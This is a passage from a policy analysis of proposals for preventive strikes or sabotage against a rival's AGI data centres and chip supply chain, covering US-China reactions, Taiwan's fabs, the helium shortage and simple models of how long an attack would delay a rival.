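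Many headlines misrepresented the exercise as a call for war. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German news article titled "crazy proposal", announced that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributed that recommendation to Stokes and said he considered AGI inevitable, when he had only assumed it. The claim also entered an AI incident database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, through an AI-generated entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, which carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

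Stokes writes in his report that the United States could try to sabotage a leading rival's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". In passages quoted by TechRadar, he calls kinetic attacks the final and most dangerous option. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, he thinks bombing would cross an important threshold in US-China relations. Yet he includes preventive strikes, before China has AGI, among the measures to consider. At an online event on 3 September, he urged the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to Huaqiao Net (2026), a Chinese-language site that relied on the South China Morning Post.

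So Stokes asked the government to prepare for the decision without telling it what to decide. That distinction may not reassure Beijing much, because a state that has planned a strike can carry one out sooner than a state that has not. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected that attacking Chinese data centres over their possible future use would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

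The report is also one analyst's work, and CNAS takes no institutional positions, according to the standard notice in another publication (CNAS, 2025). An earlier commentary on its site, summarising an article in The Dispatch (2025), placed military preemption at one extreme of the AGI debate and urged humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

Exercises of the kind Stokes wants already exist. RAND has run one six times, with participants advising an imaginary US president. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, they first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has committed $200 billion to reaching AGI within 12 months. They must then assess what this means for national security and recommend a response. An exercise like this can help officials discover, before a real crisis, where they disagree about what would count as sufficient evidence. It can't show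 how Chinese leaders would respond to an attack.

### How the idea looks from China

China's foreign ministry does not appear to have responded publicly to the report, but state media did. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed that CNAS has close ties to official Washington. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. The Shanghai outlet Kankan News (2026) interviewed Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, under a headline that attributed the talk of attack to American anxiety. The article on Huaqiao Net was nearly as hostile, but noted that a think-tank report is not US government policy.

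Other Chinese experts emphasise dangers that both countries share. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre in Beijing, accepts that no major power wants to fall behind in AI. But it argues that the two governments should discuss AI safety at a high level because the worst risks cross borders. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

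The arguments above concern an American attack on China, but a Chinese attack on the United States may be more important to consider. The United States leads in frontier AI and has far more compute, so China is more likely to fear falling permanently behind. How much Beijing worries about American AGI is uncertain. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI widely across the economy and are not trying to reach AGI (Chan 2026). Stokes, by contrast, sees AGI rising on Beijing's list of priorities, though not yet dominating it. Two scholars at China's National Defense University, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, have written in the armed forces' newspaper about how AGI would change war, so at least some people in the military take it seriously.

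A government that isn't racing towards AGI could still fear a rival that is. But if Chinese leaders expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, they would see less reason to risk a war to delay an American model by a year or two. Public statements can't settle whether they would attack, because no government would advertise plans to sabotage another's data centres.

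### The strike condition

A simple inequality helps to compare these cases. It is a simplification made for this purpose, and no military uses it as a formula. An attack looks worthwhile to a state when

q × D × v > c + r

Here q is the attacker's estimate of its chance of success, D is the number of years by which a successful attack would delay the rival, and v is the value to the attacker of each year of delay. The attacker's loss from mounting the attack is c, and its expected loss from retaliation is r. The quantities v, c and r share one scale with arbitrary units.

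With v = 10, c + r = 12 and D = 2, the attack looks worthwhile if the attacker thinks its chance of success is above 60 percent. At 80 percent, the left side is 0.8 × 2 × 10 = 16, which is more than 12, but at 50 percent it is only 10.

Much of the disagreement is about v. A "wonder weapon" of the kind Mitre describes would make v enormous. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence at an acceptable cost, and might fail. If he is right, each year of delay is worth less and fewer attacks would be worthwhile. A later section covers estimates of D, which depend on how quickly the rival could rebuild or move its work elsewhere.

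Between nuclear powers, r is the most troubling term. Suppose that c is 2 and that a strike carries a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war, which would mean a loss of 1,000 for the attacker. The expected loss from retaliation, r, is then 10, which gives the total of 12 used above. If the chance of nuclear war is 2 percent instead, the total rises to 22, and even the attack with an 80 percent chance of success is a bad choice. Nobody can measure such a probability to within one percentage point, so two competent advisers who agree on everything else could still give their president opposite advice.

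The inequality also shows why a state might start low on the escalation ladder. A covert cyberattack might have a 70 percent chance of delaying the rival by only six months. With v still at 10, the left side is 3.5. If the attack is cheap and hard to trace, so that c + r is 3, it looks worthwhile even though it would achieve far less than bombing. With these made-up numbers, bombing offers a larger net gain (4 against 0.5), but a slightly higher estimate of nuclear risk would erase that gain. A cautious government would have good reason to prefer the cyberattack, provided it was right that it would not be caught.

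### How a plan to harden can invite an attack

The condition describes a single moment, but a government can also wait. Waiting is often sensible because the rival's project may fail or prove harmless, and a year of intelligence work may reveal whether it will. Waiting becomes less attractive if the rival has announced plans to harden its sites, for example by moving them underground.

Suppose the attacker is unsure how dangerous the project is. A year's delay is equally likely to be worth 15 or 5, so the average is still 10. The attacker will know which within a year. An attack at that point would still delay the project by two years, and c + r would still be 12. The table gives the expected net gain, which is the left side of the condition minus the right.

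| The rival's plans | Strike now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening: q stays at 0.8 | 4 | 6 |
| Hardening complete within the year: q falls to 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

Striking now is worth 4 to the attacker. If the rival does not plan to harden its facilities, waiting is worth more. A strike next year brings a net gain of 12 if the project turns out to be dangerous, and the attacker refrains and gains nothing if it turns out to be harmless, so waiting is worth 6 on average. If the rival does plan to harden its facilities, a strike next year against a dangerous project would gain only 3. Waiting is then worth 1.5 on average, and the attacker does better by striking now. The plan gives the attacker a reason to strike before the hardening is done, even though the rival has not become more threatening and the plan may be purely defensive.

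The result depends on the order of events. If the sites were already hardened, with q at 0.5 today, the attacker would expect to lose 2 by striking immediately, and so would wait. Protection that has been announced but not finished can therefore encourage an attack that finished protection would discourage, and this danger lasts until construction ends.

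## How vulnerable is the chip supply chain?

A rival could try to hold back another country's AI by cutting off its supply of new chips instead of attacking its data centres. Accelerators already in use would keep working, so this would limit growth rather than reduce existing capacity. But the rival would need to disrupt far fewer sites than if it targeted data centres, and most of these chip supply sites are outside the United States. Many are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and has not ruled out taking by force.

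### From lithography machine to server

Chip factories, called fabs, build up circuits in layers on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Lithography machines print the pattern of each layer with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. According to the OECD, fabs need EUV to make chips at 5 nanometres (nm) and below, including AI accelerators. Labels such as 5nm and 3nm refer to generations of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer.

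ASML delivers only a few dozen EUV machines a year. SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, ordered $7.9 billion worth in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. If ASML stopped production, fabs could keep using their existing machines but would eventually need ASML's spare parts and engineers.

TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. It is a foundry, meaning that it manufactures other companies' designs. Counterpoint Research puts its share of foundry revenue at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6.4 percent for Samsung. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) forecasts a 44 percent share for the year, using a broader definition of the market that includes companies making chips of their own design. Both figures cover all kinds of chips, so they understate how much AI depends on TSMC.

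Intel and Samsung could take over some of TSMC's work. Both had 2nm-class products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But engineers design a chip for one manufacturer's process, and adapting it to another can take a year or more. Neither company makes leading-edge chips for customers on anything like TSMC's scale.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one accelerator. TSMC does most of this packaging in Taiwan with a method called CoWoS, and Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month. Contract manufacturers such as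 Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then build the accelerators into servers. These three are Taiwanese but have factories in several countries.

| Step | Main firms and places | Position | Time to replace lost capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, Netherlands | Only maker | Probably more than five years |
| Leading fabs | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Nearly all leading AI chips | Four to five years outside Taiwan |
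| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, several countries | Nearly all HBM | Two to three years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Most AI accelerators | Two to three years |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others, Asia and North America | Many suppliers | Months to a year |

The time for fabs is based on TSMC's projects, and the other times are rough estimates. TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020 and began production there in late 2024. It has proposed to start building a possible second American site, in Texas, in 2027, open it in 2031 and reach full operation in 2032, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. The same article estimates that one 2nm-class unit producing about 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion.

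After the equipment is installed, testing the production lines and increasing output can take up to another year, and longer for the newest chips, which go through more than 1,000 manufacturing steps, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). In an emergency, a government could waive permits and pay for faster construction. TSMC has already sped up construction from an average of four fab phases a year to nine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. But many of the engineers who know how to build fabs and bring them into production live in Taiwan, and a war there could trap or kill them.

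### How far Arizona and China can replace Taiwan

TSMC's first Arizona fab mass-produces 4nm chips and contributes to profits. The company has finished building the second and plans to start 3nm volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. It expects to move equipment into the third in September 2027 and had begun preparing the site for the fourth by July 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. The existing output matters for AI because Nvidia is a customer, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom*, published by WPXI.

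President Trump visited Arizona on 4 December for the groundbreaking of the fifth phase of TSMC's site. That day, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion of investment, which could bring the total to $365 billion, according to *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026). The company had already planned 12 fabs and packaging plants in Arizona, according to a Reuters report on Boursorama, *Trump va donner le coup d'envoi des travaux d'extension de TSMC*.

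Taiwan will still make most leading-edge chips for years. TSMC has produced 2nm chips there in volume since late 2025, a generation ahead of what its second Arizona fab will make in 2027. It is developing nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants worldwide, 13 of them in Taiwan. TSMC intends to eventually make about 30 percent of its 2nm and more advanced chips in Arizona (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*). TrendForce expects the United States to hold about 28 percent of the world's advanced manufacturing capacity by 2030 (SemiMedia).

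Packaging is a further limit. In 2025, the first chips TSMC made in Arizona went to Taiwan for advanced packaging, according to TrendForce (2025). New Electronics' *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years* reported that year that TSMC's first Arizona packaging plant was due to use a different method, which would leave CoWoS dependent on Taiwan. TSMC has since strengthened a packaging partnership in Arizona with the American company Amkor, according to TechInsights' *Chip Observer*. Until enough packaging capacity also moves to the United States, a blockade of Taiwan could prevent American-made processors from being packaged into accelerators.

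China has a chip supply that does not pass through Taiwan, but it is small and inefficient. According to Counterpoint Research, China's leading foundry, SMIC, ranks third in the world, behind Samsung, and had record revenue in the third quarter of 2026. IDC expects China's total foundry capacity to exceed Taiwan's by 2028, SemiMedia reports, but much of the investment is in older kinds of chips. Export controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, so SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips with older machines, which takes more steps and produces more defective chips. Chinese companies are also behind in HBM. Estimates of China's AI chip output vary too widely to give a reliable share.

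### Destruction or blockade in a war

The supply of chips from Taiwan could stop in three ways. A war could destroy the fabs, a blockade could cut off their trade or energy, or their owner or an ally could disable them to keep them from China.

A state at war may treat a chip plant as a military target, as Ukraine has shown by repeatedly striking Russian microelectronics factories that supply the arms industry. Kremniy El, a large chipmaker in Bryansk, suspended production after a drone attack in January 2025. Ukraine's motive was to reduce Russia's weapons output, which resembles the wartime motive described earlier and has nothing to do with frontier AI. The attacks also provide little evidence of how long a leading fab would take to repair, because Kremniy El makes much simpler chips.

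Taiwan's fabs could suffer heavy damage in an invasion even if neither side targeted them. China would have some reason to spare them, since it might hope to use them afterwards. But a fab needs clean air, stable electricity and a steady supply of chemicals, and fighting nearby could interrupt all three.

A blockade of Taiwan could stop chip production without damaging the fabs. Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy. Natural gas generates nearly half of its electricity, and the island stores only enough gas for roughly two weeks. If deliveries stopped, the government would have to choose between powering fabs, homes and hospitals. China could vary the pressure, for example by inspecting some ships and turning others back, and could lift the blockade in return for concessions. Washington would have to decide whether to use force first. Deciding to use force would be easier in an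 invasion, because China would already have started the fighting.

China can also apply milder pressure by restricting rare-earth exports. TSMC has begun looking for equipment that uses fewer rare-earth components in case such restrictions interrupt supplies. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) describes the talks with suppliers as preliminary.

### The helium shortage of 2026

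Chipmakers lost a large part of their helium supply in the Iran war. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and equipment and to find leaks in vacuum chambers, and they have no good substitute for many of these uses. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium in 2025 (about 63 million of 190 million cubic metres). Iranian attacks on its Ras Laffan gas complex shut down production at the start of the war.

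Qatar said the damage to the plant would cut its annual helium exports by 14 percent and could take up to five years to repair, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. The immediate loss was far greater because Qatar ships nearly all its helium through the Strait of Hormuz, where the war had stopped most traffic. This is a reason to take a blockade of Taiwan as seriously as an attack on its fabs.

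The main chipmaking countries relied heavily on Qatari helium. South Korea bought nearly 65 percent of its helium from Qatar in 2025 (Jacobs, *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*). Taiwan got nearly 88 percent of its helium from Qatar, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Helium prices for immediate delivery more than doubled. Airgas, an American supplier, told one customer to expect no more than half its usual amount. Tom's Hardware warned that the shortage would affect fabs within weeks.

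The largest chipmakers seem to have avoided a serious loss of output. SK Hynix said it had enough helium in stock and several suppliers, and TSMC expected little effect in the short term. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, 41 percent higher than a year earlier. Price increases explain part of this, but Counterpoint Research found that TSMC's 3nm production was running at full capacity. Chipmakers can probably outbid most other buyers of helium, since it is a small part of the cost of an advanced chip.

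In October, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* still described the supply chain as in crisis. Asian buyers had turned from Qatar to the United States, and Wang's (2026) *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* identified this change as a new danger. Stocks and other suppliers gave the industry time to adjust to the loss of one input, but they would help much less if Taiwan lost most of its imports at once.

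### The silicon shield

The idea that chips protect Taiwan dates back to at least 2001, when the journalist Craig Addison called it the "silicon shield" in a book. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase in 2021. Taiwanese chips might deter China from attacking because its own economy needs them, or because the United States and others need them so much that they would defend the island.

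How well Taiwan's chip industry protects it from China depends on what Chinese and American leaders would sacrifice. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it sold large amounts of gas to Europe, and it lost much of that trade. Chinese leaders regard Taiwan as a matter of national unity and might accept great economic damage to gain control of it. The United States depends on Taiwanese chips, but that does not guarantee it would help defend the island. A president might decide that the chips were not worth a war with China, especially since the war could destroy the fabs.

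The shield also gives Taiwan and the United States different interests. Washington sees its dependence on the island as a danger that more American fabs would reduce, while many people in Taiwan see that dependence as protection. TrendForce reported that Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, claimed in September 2025 that Taiwan made 95 percent of the chips the United States depends on, and said he wanted to raise the American share of world output from 2 to 40 percent. The 95 percent figure is plausible only for the most advanced chips. Taiwan's government rejected an American suggestion to divide production equally between the two countries, and Taiwan has debated limits on how advanced TSMC's foreign fabs may be.

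### Threatening to destroy the fabs

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed using China's dependence on TSMC to deter an invasion of Taiwan. They think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so deterrence by denial has become weak. They also doubt that Beijing would believe an American threat to fight a great-power war. Their plan relies on deterrence by punishment without an American attack. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, which would deprive Chinese high-tech industry of its most important supplier during the war.

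Beijing might doubt that Taiwan would go through with destroying its fabs, so McKinney and Harris suggest a mechanism that would destroy them automatically once an invasion was confirmed. The United States would prepare to evacuate the engineers. They cite the precedent of Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to destroy the iron ore mines that made it valuable to Germany. They would combine the threat with sanctions, preparations for guerrilla resistance and a promise that Washington would not support Taiwan's formal independence, because they don't expect any one penalty to be enough. They accept that destroying the fabs would have a great economic cost.

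An automatic mechanism would make the threat more credible, but somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as an invasion. China might seize a small outlying island or impose a blockade, and Taiwan would not want to destroy its main industry over either. The mechanism could also destroy the industry in response to a false alarm, which would be catastrophic.

Elbridge Colby, who later became the Pentagon's head of policy, said that destroying TSMC would be imperative if China tried to capture it, and that the job shouldn't be left to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*. An American threat would be more believable than a Taiwanese one, since the United States would not be destroying its own largest company. It would also mean that an ally might bomb Taiwan while claiming to defend it. In 2023, Taiwan's defence minister,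 Chiu Kuo-cheng, responded to similar American talk by saying that the armed forces would not tolerate it.

Another criticism is that destroying TSMC could hurt Taiwan more than China. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* makes this argument and adds that it would weaken Taiwan's defence, because Taiwan's own forces need advanced chips for their missiles. The article also argues that a costly signal is not necessarily effective, and recommends a chip embargo instead. This would keep the fabs working for Taiwan and its friends, at least for as long as Taiwan held out.

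The most damaging objection to blowing up Taiwan's fabs during an invasion came from its intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong. He told legislators in 2022 that this would be unnecessary, because TSMC could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment and materials. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had made much the same argument. ASML could reportedly also disable its machines in Taiwan remotely. If Chen and Liu are right, China would already expect to capture fabs it could not run, so explosives would add little to the deterrent. A remote shutdown might also allow production to restart if the invasion failed. Explosives would achieve more than a shutdown only if China could eventually run the fabs with captured staff or learn to copy the machines inside.

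### Does competition over AI make Taiwan safer?

McKinney and Harris wrote in 2021, before the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China. They described TSMC as China's most important chip supplier and cited an estimate that only 6 percent of the chips used in China in 2020 were made there. The threat to destroy the fabs is weaker now, at least for AI, because export controls have already deprived China of many of the chips it would lose.

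Taiwanese fabs make Nvidia's chips, and China still gets some of them through smuggling. In 2024 analysts also found that one of Huawei's AI accelerators contained a processor made by TSMC, despite American restrictions. China would therefore lose something if the fabs stopped, though much less than the United States would.

Suppose that the United States adds 70 units of AI compute in a year and China adds 10, which is close to their actual shares since 2022. Suppose also that Taiwan's fabs supply 90 percent of the American chips and half of the Chinese ones. Without Taiwan, the United States would add 7 units and China 5, so the ratio of new American to new Chinese compute would fall from 7:1 to 1.4:1. The percentages for Taiwan's share are invented, and the United States would keep its large stock of existing chips, but its lead in new compute would clearly shrink. A Chinese government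 that feared American superintelligence could therefore see the loss of the fabs as a gain.

That fear would make Taiwan less safe. Cutting off Taiwan's chips would delay American AI enough to benefit China, without an attack on American soil. The expected retaliation might still be severe, because the United States could join the war to protect its chip supply. If Kyle Chan is right that Beijing is not trying to reach AGI, the AI motive adds little to its much older reasons for wanting Taiwan. On balance, competition over AI probably makes Taiwan somewhat less safe, though it also gives Washington a stronger reason to defend the island.

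As chip production in Arizona grows, cutting off Taiwan would do less each year to slow American AI. A Chinese government that wanted to slow it this way would therefore have a reason to act before the new fabs were ready. An announced but unfinished plan to harden a data centre creates the same problem. Once the fabs were ready, China would lose this reason to act early, but the United States would also have less need to defend Taiwan.

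## How long would an attack delay a rival's AI?

An attack on fabs soon deprives a country of more compute than an attack on its data centres would, because the world now installs more AI compute in a year than it had in total when the year began. In both cases the delay depends heavily on how the victim responds, which is the hardest part to predict.

### A worked illustration

The figures in this illustration are simplified and do not forecast any real attack. Suppose that a country's installed compute grows by a factor of G each year and that an attack destroys a share f of it. New chips keep arriving on schedule. The lag is the number of years one would have to go back, on the path without an attack, to find the country with as little compute as it has now. After t years,

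lag = −ln(1 − f × G^(−t)) / ln G

If a country's compute grows 2.5-fold each year and an attack destroys 90% of it, the country is initially set back 2.5 years. The lag falls to 0.5 years after one year and 0.2 after two. It shrinks quickly because in the first year alone the country installs 1.5 times as much compute as it had before the attack.

Now suppose that the attacker leaves the data centres alone but cuts the supply of new chips by 90 percent for good. Then

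lag = t − ln(1 + 0.1 × (G^t − 1)) / ln G

The lag starts at zero because the existing chips still work. It grows to about 0.8 years after one year and 1.5 years after two, then levels off just below 2.5 years.

The victim recovers in less time than the lag suggests. A country that loses 90 percent of its compute falls back to where it was 2.5 years earlier, but it regains the lost ground in about eight months because it now adds chips much faster than it did then. If superintelligence needs the amount of compute that the country would have had in T years without the attack, destroying a share f of its installed chips delays superintelligence by ln(1 + f × G^(−T)) / ln G. The last column of the table gives this delay when T is one year.

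| Attack | Lag at once (years) | Lag after 1 year | Lag after 2 years | Delay to a goal one year away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed compute destroyed | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Supply of new chips cut by 90% | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both, and 90% of later additions destroyed | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.0 |

This delay is D in the strike condition. With the other values used there, a single attack on data centres one year before the goal would bring the attacker a gain of about 3 and a loss of 12.

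A growth factor of 2.5 is close to current estimates. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. The total stock will grow at the same rate if the trend lasts long enough. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth of compute capacity a little higher, at 2.6 times in a year, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. If G is 3 rather than 2.5, the lag one year after a 90 percent loss falls from 0.5 years to 0.3.

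The illustration assumes that new chips arrive on time, which is plausible for the first few months. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were operating, because chips take three to six months to install. Many of the rest, which were in transit or waiting to be switched on, would have survived an attack on working sites. Chips delivered later would need new buildings and electricity, which take about two years for a typical American project. Projects already under construction would therefore provide most of the early recovery, unless the attacker hit those too.

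### The 2026 strike model

A computer model published in 2026 gives a more detailed estimate for the United States and China. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles. The model estimates how long an attack would delay a country in reaching two thresholds, one for a superhuman AI researcher and one for superintelligence. Both thresholds come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

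The author took the growth of the world's compute from a published forecast and its distribution among sites from Epoch AI's data. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute, but its share falls to 9 percent by the date of the attack because the author expects tighter limits on imports, smuggling and the remote use of foreign chips. Equations from the AI Futures Project convert compute into algorithmic progress, which depends on compute because researchers need chips for their experiments. The author varied the share of national compute destroyed, whether the attack included chip factories, whether it continued, and what the victim did with the surviving chips.

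The minimal scenario has two versions. In the first, the attacker destroys 50 to 90 percent of existing compute by hitting the largest data centres, which has very little effect on the overall timeline if the victim keeps building. In the second, the attacker destroys leading fabs and advanced packaging plants, which can cause a delay nearly ten times as long if the attack comes early enough.

The medium scenario combines the two. Its longest delay is not much longer than that of an attack on fabs alone, but it remains effective until later in the race. A country that has just lost most of its chips depends far more on new ones, so losing its suppliers sets it back more. The third row of the table shows the same effect in a simpler form. In the maximal scenario, the attacker also destroys 90 percent of new compute every month, indefinitely, which amounts to a long war even if the attacker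 targets only AI.

Attacks in the last year before superintelligence caused delays of no more than three years in any of these scenarios. Earlier attacks caused longer delays. In the scenario where an attack cut the leading developer's present and future compute by 90 percent and also hit the supply chain, the delay was about 7.5 years at its longest and fell towards six months as the end of training approached. The author estimates an overall delay of one to five years, so an attacker that wanted to stop superintelligence permanently would have to keep attacking or reach an agreement with the victim.

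Even a delay of a few years would require strikes on several dozen sites. The author considers this count conservative, but it may be much too low for an attack on data centres. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, and 72 percent of the world total is in the United States. Even if all 96 sites were American, destroying them would remove only about 64 percent of the country's compute. The model assumes that compute will become more concentrated, which would reduce the number of targets, but the 2026 data do not suggest that a quick strike could remove 90 percent.

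Destroying only the largest campus would cause an even shorter delay. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued, a larger site would open within months. The developer that lost the campus might still suffer badly if it could not rent a replacement.

### Pooling the chips that survive

A government could respond to an attack by giving the surviving chips to its leading developer. In the strike model, that developer receives 90 percent of the surviving chips and of all chips built afterwards, stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. If the attacker has hit only the supply chain, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI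 could therefore speed up the American project that worried China most.

Pooling works so well because the leading developers use a modest share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of it at the end of 2025, and the top five developers together probably used less than half. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading developer uses 15. If 37 percent of those 15 units serve customers, as the strike model assumes at the outset, about 9.5 remain for research. If an attack destroys 90 of the country's 100 units and the government gives the developer 9 of the surviving 10 for research, its researchers have almost as much compute as before.

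This protection will weaken if the leading developers take a larger share of compute in peacetime. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute. Their compute grows a third faster than the total, and they hold about 80 percent within five years. A developer that already used half of the 100 units would have about 32 for research before the attack and could still get only 9 afterwards.

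In the model, the government also pools the chips in the same month as the attack, which seems optimistic. The surviving chips would probably be spread over many small sites and several owners, and software written for Nvidia's chips does not run unchanged on Google's or Amazon's. The distance between sites would hinder a large training run more than it would hinder AI systems that help with research. Companies and public services that relied on the confiscated chips would lose them during a national emergency, and the government might decide that some of these users mattered more than AI research.

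### Would anyone keep building?

The strike model's most important assumption may be that the victim sticks to its construction plans. The author expects an attack to frighten private investors and insurers, and says the results apply to a government determined to replace the lost funding. Most large projects in the Gulf continued after Iran's attacks, but those attacks were a limited campaign against general cloud services. Investors would have more to fear from an enemy that had announced it would destroy frontier compute wherever it appeared.

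In the worked illustration, a country loses 90 percent of its compute. If the amount it adds each year keeps growing, a goal that was one year away slips by about four months. If that amount stays at its level in the year before the attack, the goal slips by three years. The lack of growth alone would cause 1.5 years of that delay, even if the attack destroyed nothing.

Growth could also slow without an attack. The big cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on AI chips and data centres, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that this spending will keep growing rapidly after 2026. Slower growth would make destroyed compute harder to replace. With G at 1.5, for example, the lag one year after the loss of 90 percent is 2.3 years instead of 0.5. An attack on data centres could therefore delay a rival much longer after a boom than during one.

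Whether a government would replace private investors is a political question. An attack on American soil might create the will to spend almost anything, as the attacks on Pearl Harbor and New York did. But if the fabs were lost, the government could not buy many chips until new fabs opened, which would take four to five years outside Taiwan.

### How much compute does AI research need?

A loss of compute does not erase algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If only chips are counted, and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold loss sets a country back 2.5 years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient every year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year and the same loss sets the country back only 1.1 years.

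Automating AI research could make progress much faster. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a rough median guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after a company fully automates its research. At that rate, a tenfold loss of effective compute would set the company back only two months, as long as the research did not slow down.

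Losing chips would slow automated AI research, because the automated researchers run on the same chips as their experiments. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make this research about five times as fast, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an analysis of the project's proposal for a US-China deal on AI. If the effect is the same in reverse, a rival that lost 90 percent of its compute would need five years to do a year's work, a delay of four years. A separate calculation with the project's model gives a slowdown of about six times, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. Both figures assume that compute stays at a tenth of its old level throughout, so the delay would be shorter if the rival regained some of it sooner. The same loss could mean a delay of two months or four years, depending on how badly a shortage of chips slows research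 and how long the shortage lasts. No company has yet fully automated its research, so there is no direct evidence of how long the delay would be.

The strike model may understate this slowdown. The AI Futures Project's original equations multiply all the compute ever used for training by the efficiency of the newest algorithms. They therefore treat a discovery made after the attack as if it improved training runs completed years earlier. In reality, the developer would have to use scarce compute to benefit from the discovery. If the strike model measures effective compute in the same way, as it appears to, it makes recovery too easy, and the three-year limit is less reliable than it looks.

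### Cyberattacks and the loss of staff

The model counts only destroyed compute, so it is of little use for estimating the delay from milder forms of sabotage. Delaney counts an attack as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. His list of possible attacks begins with cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, and also includes killing leading researchers. A rival might use such methods to delay a project by six months while leaving nearly every chip intact.

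Cyberattacks may be hard to repeat. The strike model's author expects companies to fix each weakness after an attacker uses it, and to isolate their most sensitive systems after a few serious incidents. But a cyberattack could also have effects that can't be measured by counting chips. If a rival tampered with a model during training, or merely claimed to have done so, the owner might not dare to use it for military work. Checking the model could take months, and retraining it might take longer.

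Losing researchers would probably matter most in the near future, while people still direct most of the work. Once AI systems do nearly all the research, chips become the main constraint, and a developer could copy its automated researchers onto any surviving hardware. The engineers who build and run fabs may remain hard to replace for longer. Adding these losses to the strike model would lengthen the estimated delays, particularly for early attacks, but nobody has good data on how much.

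The attacker might also gain less from each year of delay than the simulation suggests. Delay is useful if researchers use it to make AI safer or if governments use it to negotiate. After a strike, the victim would more likely put its remaining AI work under military control, move it to protected sites and take fewer precautions to catch up. A year gained by force would then be worth less to the attacker than a year gained by agreement, so v would be lower in the strike condition, in addition to D being uncertain.

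### Early attacks and late evidence

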